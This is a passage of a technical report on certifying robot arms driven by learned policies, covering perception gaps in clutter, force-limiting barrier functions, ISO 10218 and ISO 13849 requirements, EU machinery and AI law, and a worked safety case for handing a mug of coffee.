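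Clutter reduced task completion for ARMTD and SPARROWS even though both planners received exact obstacle positions, and safety margins for perception error would reduce it further. Better perception alone would not be enough to prevent collisions, since most of those in Agarwal's tests remained when the filter had the hazard's exact geometry.

### Glass, piles and toppling objects

A clear drinking glass may be missing from the obstacle map even when it is in full view. Many depth cameras measure reflected light, and they can record the distance to the table behind a clear glass instead of the distance to the glass. An error bound in centimetres cannot describe this failure, because a missed glass has no estimated position. If the developer counts each miss as an infinite error, two misses in 50 calibration scenes are enough to make the conformal threshold infinite at an error rate of 5%.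 Leaving the misses out would give a finite threshold, but it would not cover undetected glasses.

Removing one object from a pile can shift the others. The filter's map is then out of date, and a path that was free may be blocked, including the robot's path of retreat. How the pile moves depends on friction and on contacts hidden from the camera. A cautious filter would treat any space the pile could slide into as occupied until the robot has looked again.

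A standing object can reach much further by toppling than by sliding. A cereal box 30 centimetres tall can strike a glass 25 centimetres away as it topples, and the glass may then roll into something else. The arm can cause this without touching the glass, so keeping the arm away from fragile objects is not enough. A simple, conservative rule links any two objects if either could hit the other by falling or rolling, and forbids unintended contact with any object linked to something fragile or to a person. On a crowded table, this rule may forbid contact with almost everything.

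The force needed to topple an object can be very small. For a box of mass $m$ and depth $b$ that does not slide, a horizontal push at height $z$ topples it if

$$F > \frac{m g b}{2z},$$

where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. A 500-gram cereal box six centimetres deep topples when something pushes it at a height of 25 centimetres with about 0.6 newtons, roughly the weight of an egg. A force limit chosen to prevent injury to people would generally be far too high to protect the box.

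### When the task requires contact

Picking up a mug, sliding plates apart and taking a book from a tight row all require contact, so the safe set must limit the force on an object or how far the object moves. Learned safety filters can represent such limits. Those by Nakamura and colleagues and by Seo and colleagues reduced failures in tasks where an arm had to touch closely packed blocks, but neither formally bounds the force.

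A barrier function can provide one under simpler assumptions. Suppose the contact behaves like a spring of stiffness $k$, so that the force $F$ rises by $k$ times the distance the gripper moves after touching. Taking $h = F_{\max} - F$ as the barrier gives

$$v \le \frac{\alpha\,(F_{\max} - F)}{k}.$$

With a force limit of 20 newtons, an $\alpha$ of 10 per second and a stiffness of 20,000 newtons per metre, the gripper may be moving at no more than one centimetre per second when it touches an object. If soft padding lowers the stiffness to 2,000 newtons per metre, the speed limit rises to ten centimetres per second. This calculation assumes that the controller can measure the force and that the object does not move. It leaves out the impact of a heavy arm.

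The arm can enter unseen space without knowing where the objects are if it keeps to the same speed limit, so that any contact stays below the force limit. At one centimetre per second, the unpadded gripper takes 30 seconds to reach 30 centimetres behind the cereal box, compared with three seconds for the padded gripper. To keep the box from toppling, the force limit drops to 0.5 newtons, and even the padded gripper would need two minutes.

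To limit how far it displaces an object, the arm has to detect contact and stop. At ten centimetres per second, with a delay of 50 milliseconds before braking at 2.5 metres per second squared, the gripper travels another seven millimetres after contact. A plate that stops sliding when the gripper stops pushing moves no further than that, but a ball can roll away and a tall bottle can topple. The sensors also need to cover every part of the arm that might touch something, because a force sensor at the wrist does not register contact at the elbow.

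### What remains of fallback and recovery

Which guarantee still holds depends on how the fallback would respond to the hidden states. The table applies the results above to an arm in clutter.

| Response | What has to be true of the unseen space | How long the guarantee lasts | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake and hold position | The braking path is clear, nobody is pinned, and what the gripper holds is safe at rest | Indefinitely, if the brakes hold | No higher than the probability of these conditions |
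| Retrace the path out of the shelf | Nothing has moved into the path or leans on the arm | Until the arm is outside, then as above | No higher than the probability that the path is clear |
| Switch to a camera-free fallback after a vision failure | The trusted sensors are accurate, and the fallback plan was safe before the failure | One run of limited length | 95% in the example with 99 recorded failures and no shift |
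| Steer around objects using estimated positions | The estimator detects every object, and new runs resemble the calibration runs | Five seconds in Jahanshahi and Chen's example | 95% for their simulated robot |
| Return to the task with a learned recovery policy | The policy works in the actual arrangement of objects | No proven period | Only a measured success rate for similar scenes |

Braking keeps the strongest guarantee because it uses the least information about the scene, but that guarantee is only as reliable as the claim that nobody is trapped. Recovery usually involves moving among the objects again, and often touching them, so it depends on details that clutter hides. A developer can allow recovery only when a verified fallback remains available at every step. The robot then stays safe under that fallback's assumptions even if the recovery fails, but it may stop often.

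The failure probabilities of different parts of the system also add up. If the estimate of the scene, the alarm for vision failures and the fallback's own assumptions each fail with a probability of at most 5%, the combined guarantee holds with a probability of at least 85%. That figure is for a single run, so it gives little assurance about a robot that performs hundreds of runs a day.

### Looking, touching and yielding

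More information can split one ambiguous observation into two that allow different responses. Suppose a second camera detects the jar in 60% of the scenes that contain one and never reports a jar that is not there. Then $\delta$ is 0.6, and a filter that may permit at most 1% of unsafe withdrawals must still refuse at least 39% of safe ones. Four independent views with the same detection rate raise $\delta$ to about 0.97, so the limit no longer forces the filter to refuse many safe withdrawals. Four cameras blocked by the same forearm would all miss the jar together, so the placement of the views matters more than their number.

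A wrist camera can provide new views if the arm looks before it reaches. In the antenna experiment by Vahs and colleagues, the clearest evidence here for this approach, gathering information first raised success from 5% to 95% at the same level of safety. That robot was locating itself in a known map, whereas an arm would be looking for an unknown number of objects. The arm also has to keep a safe fallback available while it moves the camera.

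Touch can provide information where cameras cannot see. Vahs and colleagues' floating platform located itself by bumping into walls, then passed through a narrow corridor. Those walls were fixed, but an arm feeling its way behind a cereal box can knock over the glass it is trying to find. Tactile sensors along the forearm would help the robot tell a jar from a pinned hand in the shelf without exploratory movement, because the two would probably press on the arm in different places and with different forces.

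Compliant hardware also helps by giving the controller another action. Suppose the arm can hold its position softly, supporting loads of up to 20 newtons but giving way to a stronger push. It can then support the jar if the jar presses on the forearm with three newtons, and if a hand is there instead, the person can push the arm away. Provided that 20 newtons does not injure the hand, holding softly is safe in both scenes, and the controller doesn't need to know which one it is in. If the shelf contains both the jar and the hand, however, pushing the arm away to free the hand may bring down the jar.

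## What machinery standards and law would require of the evidence

To get a robot arm certified, a manufacturer lists the ways the arm could hurt someone, reduces each risk, and shows that the protective measures work reliably enough. For industrial arms, most of the requirements come from two standards. ISO 10218-1 covers the robot itself, and ISO 10218-2 covers the work of the integrator, the company that combines the robot with a gripper, sensors and a task. Both were revised in 2025, and *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) compares the new editions with those of 2011.

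### From risk assessment to validation

The integrator starts with a risk assessment under ISO 12100, the general standard for machinery. The assessment sets the limits of use, identifies hazards and estimates how likely and severe each harm would be. According to Hartmann and colleagues, the 2025 edition lists 22 kinds of task to consider, up from ten, including software integration and later changes to the application. Under ISO 12100, the integrator first removes the hazard by design if possible, then adds protective measures, then warns people about the remaining risk.

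Many protective measures, such as a protective stop, are safety functions, meaning that their failure immediately raises the risk. Each safety function needs a performance level (PL), a reliability grade from a to e under ISO 13849-1. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218-1 divides robots into two classes. Class I robots have a moving mass of at most 10 kilograms, a force of at most 50 newtons and a speed of at most 250 millimetres per second, and their safety functions need PL b. All other robots, including an arm that moves its gripper at half a metre per second, are in Class II, where most safety functions need PL d.

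The last step is validation, in which the manufacturer and the integrator check every protective measure by test, measurement or analysis. If the robot may touch people, the integrator has to measure the forces and pressures of that contact.

The 2025 edition no longer uses the term "collaborative robot", because whether people can safely share a space with a robot depends on the whole application, including the workpiece and the task program. A certificate for the arm alone would therefore not cover a learned policy or a workpiece such as a mug of hot coffee. Hartmann and colleagues list a new section on cybersecurity among the changes, but nothing on machine learning.

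ISO 10218-2 (ISO, 2025) does not cover a kitchen table at home, because it excludes household products and applications open to the public. It also excludes the hazards of dangerous loads such as acids and molten metal. The standard would apply only if the table were in a factory with access limited to staff, and the integrator would still have to assess the hot coffee separately.

### What PL d measures

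PL d means that a safety function has an average probability of dangerous failure per hour between one in ten million and one in a million. A dangerous failure leaves the function unable to act when someone needs it. It causes an injury only if a dangerous situation arises before anyone notices the fault.

Engineers calculate this probability from the failure rates of the parts, the number of independent channels and the share of faults that automatic tests detect. Suppose two switches can each cut power to the motors, each sticks about once in 100,000 hours, and the controller tests both every day. If they fail independently, the probability that both stick on the same day is about $(24/100{,}000)^2$, or about 2.4 in a billion per hour when spread over the day's 24 hours.

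This calculation works because hardware parts wear out at different times. A policy's wrong decisions instead come from flaws in the network's weights, which are present in every copy from the first day and take effect whenever a scene triggers them. If a policy overlooks clear glasses on white tables, the failure rate per hour depends on how often the robot encounters them as well as on the policy itself.

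ISO 13849-1 addresses faults in conventional software by setting requirements for how engineers specify, write, review and test it. Engineers can trace each of the software's requirements to the code that implements it, but a neural network has no such code for a requirement like avoiding a hand.

At 60 grasps an hour, a policy that makes a dangerous mistake in one of every 10,000 grasps makes six such mistakes per thousand hours. That is 6,000 times the upper limit on the rate of dangerous failures for PL d.

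### Three million hours without a failure

A developer could ignore the cause of failures and simply run the robot. If dangerous failures occur independently at a constant rate $\lambda$, the probability of seeing none in $T$ hours is $e^{-\lambda T}$. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in a million per hour, this probability has to be at most 5% at that rate:

$$e^{-\lambda T} \le 0.05, \qquad T \ge \frac{\ln 20}{10^{-6}} \approx 3 \text{ million hours}.$$

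One robot would need 342 years of operation to meet the requirement, while a thousand robots would need 125 days if they worked in conditions like those of the intended use. A single dangerous failure raises the requirement to about 4.7 million hours, and retraining the policy restarts the count.

Some statistical methods need fewer runs but require more assumptions. One is to test mainly the rare situations in which the harm can occur. Suppose that a hand is in the arm's path in one of every 1,000 grasps, and that the arm can hit a hand only in those cases. At 60 grasps an hour, the robot meets 0.06 such cases per hour, so the developer has to show that the robot fails in fewer than about one in 60,000 of these cases. This takes about 180,000 staged runs with a dummy hand, all without failure, or 3,000 hours at one run a minute. The result depends on the one-in-1,000 estimate and on whether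 the dummy hand appears where real hands do.

Another method, called splitting, breaks a rare failure into more frequent steps. The developer might find that the gripper comes within ten centimetres of a hand in one run in 100, that one in 20 of those approaches continues to three centimetres, and that one in 50 of these ends in contact. Multiplying these rates gives contact in one run in 100,000. Each step takes far fewer runs to estimate, but the developer has to restart many runs from the moment the gripper reached ten centimetres. This is possible in a simulator but not on a real table, because nobody can reset a moving arm and a moving person to that moment.

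Simulation can also reduce the number of real runs needed. The developer repeats each real run in a simulator, measures how far the two results differ, and uses this difference to correct the average of a much larger set of simulated runs. If real and simulated results have a correlation of 0.9, the variance of the estimate falls by a factor of $1/(1-0.9^2)$, or about five. This helps when the failure rate is a few per cent, but if no real run fails, the developer cannot estimate the correlation for failures.

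### A policy without safety credit

The established solution is to give the learned policy no safety credit, meaning the safety argument does not rely on the policy's behavior. Separate safety functions limit what the arm can do regardless of the commands it receives, as in a Simplex design.

ISO 10218:2025 describes functions that monitor speed, limit stopping time and stopping distance, keep the arm inside a defined space, and confirm that it is standing still. A safety controller compares the measured motion with the limits and stops the arm if it exceeds one. The limits are numbers stored in software, so the standard requires checksums that reveal changes to them. It also requires an assessment of cyber threats. For a learned policy, the integrator would also have to show that no command from the policy's computer can alter a limit.

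Two methods from ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification of 2016, allow people to work near a moving arm. Hartmann and colleagues report that the 2025 edition of ISO 10218-2 absorbs most of it:

- Speed and separation monitoring slows or stops the arm so that it is stationary before a person can reach it.
- Power and force limiting permits contact but keeps it below pain thresholds for 29 regions of the body. The limits distinguish a body part that can recoil from one that the robot clamps.

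### Separation monitoring in numbers

The required separation adds a reaction time $T_r$ to the earlier calculation for a moving hand. If the person approaches at $v_h$, the arm approaches at $v_r$ and brakes at $a$, and $C$ is a margin for measurement error and for reaching past the sensors, it is

$$S = v_h\Big(T_r + \frac{v_r}{a}\Big) + v_r T_r + \frac{v_r^2}{2a} + C.$$

The table uses illustrative values: a walking speed of 1.6 metres per second, an arm speed of 0.5 metres per second, braking of 2.5 metres per second squared, a reaction time of 150 milliseconds and a margin of 25 centimetres. A real installation would use measured stopping times. The last column adds the 177 milliseconds that a policy call took on the laptop processor in Agarwal's tests.

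| Part of the distance | Policy outside the stopping path | Policy call in the stopping path |
|---|---|---|
| Person moves before braking starts | 0.24 m | 0.52 m |
| Person moves while the arm brakes | 0.32 m | 0.32 m |
| Arm moves before braking starts | 0.08 m | 0.16 m |
| Arm moves while braking | 0.05 m | 0.05 m |
| Margin | 0.25 m | 0.25 m |
| Total | 0.94 m | 1.31 m |

The call adds $0.177 \times (1.6 + 0.5) = 0.37$ metres. The call is part of the stopping path if, for example, the stop command waits for the policy to finish computing or the policy itself decides when to stop. If the person is 0.94 metres away, the delay lowers the permitted arm speed from 0.5 to 0.16 metres per second. The calculation assumes that the call never takes longer than 177 milliseconds, which a laptop running other software cannot guarantee.

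Even with the policy outside the stopping path, separation monitoring cannot protect the hand in the mug scene while the arm works. With $v_r$ set to zero, the required separation is still 49 centimetres, and the arm may not move towards a person who is closer than that. The hand is 20 centimetres from the mug. The integrator would have to ask the person to move back, use a smaller margin and faster sensors, or switch to power and force limiting near the table.

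### A barrier function built from the standard

The usual separation monitor slows the arm along its fixed path and often stops it. Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, published a less restrictive version in June 2026. Their barrier is

$$h = \min_t d(t) - C,$$

where $d(t)$ is the predicted distance between arm and person if the arm reacts and then brakes to a stop. The prediction uses the person's measured speed and assumes that their measured acceleration stays constant. The distance can be smallest only at the start, at the end of a phase, or when arm and person move at the same speed along the line between them, so the software compares just a few moments. A filter then keeps $h$ from becoming negative, as in any barrier method.

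Parma and colleagues compared three controllers in simulated runs of 15,000 seconds, using recorded human movements.

| Controller | Laps completed | Waypoints reached | Average share of planned speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional separation monitor | 41 | 100% | 0.15 |
| Barrier filter that may leave the path freely | 994 | 63% | – |
| Barrier filter that can slow the arm and limits how far it leaves the path | 789 | 93% | 0.81 |

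The gain in productivity is large, but the filter makes a less cautious assumption about people. Suppose the arm approaches a motionless person at 0.5 metres per second. The filter predicts that the person will stay still, so the separation can shrink to about 38 centimetres before $h$ reaches zero, compared with the 94 centimetres above. If the person then lunged towards the arm at 1.6 metres per second, it would still be moving at about 0.4 metres per second when they met, even if it started braking after the usual reaction time. Parma and colleagues rely on the margin $C$ and 500 updates per second to cover such changes.

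The barrier became negative in Parma and colleagues' test on a real six-joint arm. At times the arm was still moving towards a person who was already inside the minimum distance, because the person approached faster than the arm could reverse. They suggest a larger margin to address this. Their conclusion that the framework mathematically guarantees safety therefore holds only while the person moves as predicted and the arm can accelerate as required.

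A certifier would also assess the computer. The solver missed its two-millisecond deadline in 0.0004% of control cycles, or about seven times an hour. After a missed deadline, the arm repeats its previous command for that cycle. One repeated command is probably harmless, but the developer would have to prove that. The software ran in Python on a desktop processor. The formula comes from the standard, but PL d also requires sensors, hardware and software that meet ISO 13849-1.

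### Hazards outside speed, force and space

A robot can stay within every limit on speed, force and space and still hurt someone. It may slowly pour coffee over a person's hand, pass a knife blade first, or put a hot pan on the edge of the table. The safety controller does not detect what the gripper is holding, so these actions do not trigger a stop.

Force limits for people are also too high to protect objects. The ISO/TS 15066 limit for clamping a hand is 140 newtons, more than 200 times the push that topples the cereal box in the earlier example. If the arm breaks a glass, the pieces can cut someone after the arm has stopped.

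Stopping is itself a hazard if the arm is pouring or has trapped a finger. The 2025 edition covers part of this problem by requiring the arm to hold a safe position if the power fails and by setting more detailed requirements for grippers. The integrator still has to find the remaining hazards in the risk assessment. A policy that accepts written instructions makes this harder, because a user can ask for tasks the integrator never considered.

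### The EU Machinery Regulation

In the European Union, following a standard is one way to meet the law. *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023) replaces the Machinery Directive of 2006. Pilz's *Guide to the Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2023), a white paper from a maker of safety equipment, gives 20 January 2027 as the date the Regulation's requirements become mandatory. The annex that links ISO 10218-1:2025 to European law still refers to the old Directive, so manufacturers will need an updated link before they can rely on the standard in the same way under the Regulation.

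The Regulation defines a safety component as a physical or digital component, including software, that fulfils a safety function and is sold separately. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*, a summary of the law, lists six categories of product whose conformity the manufacturer cannot assess alone. One is safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to ensure safety functions. Another is machinery with such systems built in.

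A manufacturer of these products needs a notified body, a testing organisation that an EU country has authorised for the purpose. The annex titles listed by EU-OSHA include EU type-examination, full quality assurance and unit verification. The notified body examines the design in the first procedure, the manufacturer's quality system in the second and each machine in the third.

The Regulation's definitions do not include "self-evolving". On a narrow reading, the term covers only systems that keep learning after sale, which would exclude a network with fixed weights. Cristal Standards (2025), a standards blog, argues for a broader reading in which training itself counts as evolution, so most machine-learning components would need third-party assessment. The blog has no legal authority, so a manufacturer with a fixed network would be wise to consult a notified body early.

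On either reading, the robot's category depends on whether the learned part ensures a safety function. A VLA policy without safety credit does not ensure one, so it would not put the robot in these categories. A learned monitor that triggers the protective stop, or a neural network that detects hands for a barrier filter, might put it there. The law therefore gives manufacturers a reason to keep learned components out of safety functions, even where a learned detector would protect people better.

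Retraining can have legal consequences too. A digital change counts as a substantial modification if the manufacturer did not foresee it and it creates a new hazard or increases a risk, so that the machine needs new protective measures. An update that the manufacturer planned, and whose risks the existing limits still cover, would probably not count, but one that taught the arm to handle knives might.

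The Regulation does not apply to machines built for temporary research use in laboratories. Most of the robots in the experiments described so far probably fall under this exclusion.

### The AI Act after July 2026

On 8 July 2026, the European Union amended its AI Act through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, moving machinery from Section A to Section B of the Act's Annex I. The changes took effect on 27 July. Only a few articles of the Act now apply directly to high-risk AI in machinery, and the detailed requirements will come through the Machinery Regulation. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* concludes that, in principle, a machinery manufacturer will not need a separate conformity assessment under the AI Act.

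The European Commission must add the new requirements to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation, and they must apply by 2 August 2028. They must reflect the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, including those on risk management, training data, records, human oversight, accuracy, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. Until dedicated machinery standards exist, manufacturers may rely on the standards written for the AI Act. The amendment does not change when the Machinery Regulation itself starts to apply.

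The amended Act defines a safety component more broadly than the Machinery Regulation does. Its definition includes a component whose failure endangers people or property, even if the component's purpose is not to protect anyone. A manipulation policy could qualify if its mistakes can injure someone. But it would be high-risk under this part of the Act only if the product also requires third-party assessment, so an arm with conventional safety functions may avoid the category. The Commission's new requirements may clarify this.

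### What a testing body can assess

Testing bodies such as TÜV SÜD and TÜV Rheinland assess safety controllers, scanners and the safety functions of robots against the standards above. Parma and colleagues note that suppliers have begun to offer certified camera systems that track people in real time, following a 2022 specification for vision-based protective devices, IEC TS 61496-4-3. Such a certificate covers the detection of people under stated conditions, but not tasks such as finding a clear glass or judging whether a mug is full.

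ISO and IEC have been developing ISO/IEC TS 22440, a technical specification for AI in safety functions. It builds on ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report that gives guidance but sets no requirements. A technical specification ranks below a full international standard and suits fields where methods are still changing. TS 22440 could give testing bodies a common procedure, but it would not by itself create a presumption that a product meets EU law. A developer who wants to cite it should first check which parts are in force.

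Even with a common procedure, a testing body would need evidence for a stated claim, and a benchmark's success rate does not provide that evidence. Kube and colleagues conclude that progress towards industrial use depends less on isolated benchmark results than on building safety into systems that outsiders can audit.

### A safety case for the mug

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It divides the overall conclusion into claims, identifies the mechanism each claim relies on, and gives evidence for every assumption. The table applies this method to the mug scene, moved to a factory where only trained staff have access. No claim relies on the learned policy for safety, and each "gap" marks an assumption without adequate evidence.

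| Claim | Mechanism | Assumption | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The moving arm never strikes a person who walks up | Separation monitoring | The sensors detect everyone who approaches | Certified scanner, tested in the actual layout |
| | | The arm stops in the stated time | Measurements at full speed and load |
| | | Nobody approaches faster than 1.6 m/s | Conventional value, which a lunging hand can exceed |
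| Contact does not injure the seated person's hand | Power and force limiting | Forces and pressures stay below the limits | Measurements with this gripper and this mug |
| | | The mug has no sharp edge | **Gap:** the cameras can miss a crack |
| A trapped hand comes free | The arm yields and the gripper opens | The arm senses force wherever it can trap a hand | Tests on every link |
| | | Releasing the mug is harmless | **Gap:** it may drop hot coffee on the hand |
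| The coffee does not burn anyone | Limits on tilt and acceleration | The mug sits upright in the gripper | **Gap:** no certified sensor for this |
| | | The level of the coffee is below a known height | **Gap:** hidden in a view from the side |
| The glass does not fall | Barrier filter or check of the swept space | The cameras place the glass within 18 mm | **Gap:** they may miss a clear glass altogether |
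| | | Nothing else topples into the glass | **Gap:** no bound in a cluttered scene |
| The mug does not drop | Gripper that holds its grip without power | The grip suits the weight and surface | Load tests with wet and dry mugs. **Gap:** unfamiliar mugs |
| The policy cannot weaken these protections | Separate safety controller | The controller is reliable enough | PL d calculation and fault tests |
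| | | The policy's computer cannot change the limits | Checksums and a cybersecurity assessment |

The claims about protecting people have the best evidence because they depend on distances, speeds and forces that certified equipment can measure. Separation monitoring protects a person who approaches the robot, and power and force limiting takes over when their hand is on the table. The integrator also has to show that the arm is already slow enough when the switch happens, and that this lower speed protects the person's face if they lean forward.

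Most of the gaps concern objects. More trials of the policy would narrow some of them but could not realistically demonstrate the reliability that PL d requires. ISO 12100 suggests changing the task first. A sealed lid prevents most spills, a plastic tumbler does not shatter, and a rack with a fixed slot for each mug makes the robot less dependent on its cameras. If the drink is no hotter than 45°C, spilling it on a hand is unpleasant but unlikely to cause a burn. These measures close several gaps without proving anything about the network, but they also remove much of the variety that a learned policy can handle.

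The amount of work a new version of the policy creates depends on the remaining assumptions. The scanner, the stopping times and the safety controller do not depend on the policy's weights, so the evidence for them stays valid if the arm, its limits and its task are unchanged. The load tests may need repeating, because a retrained policy may grip a mug by the rim instead of the handle.
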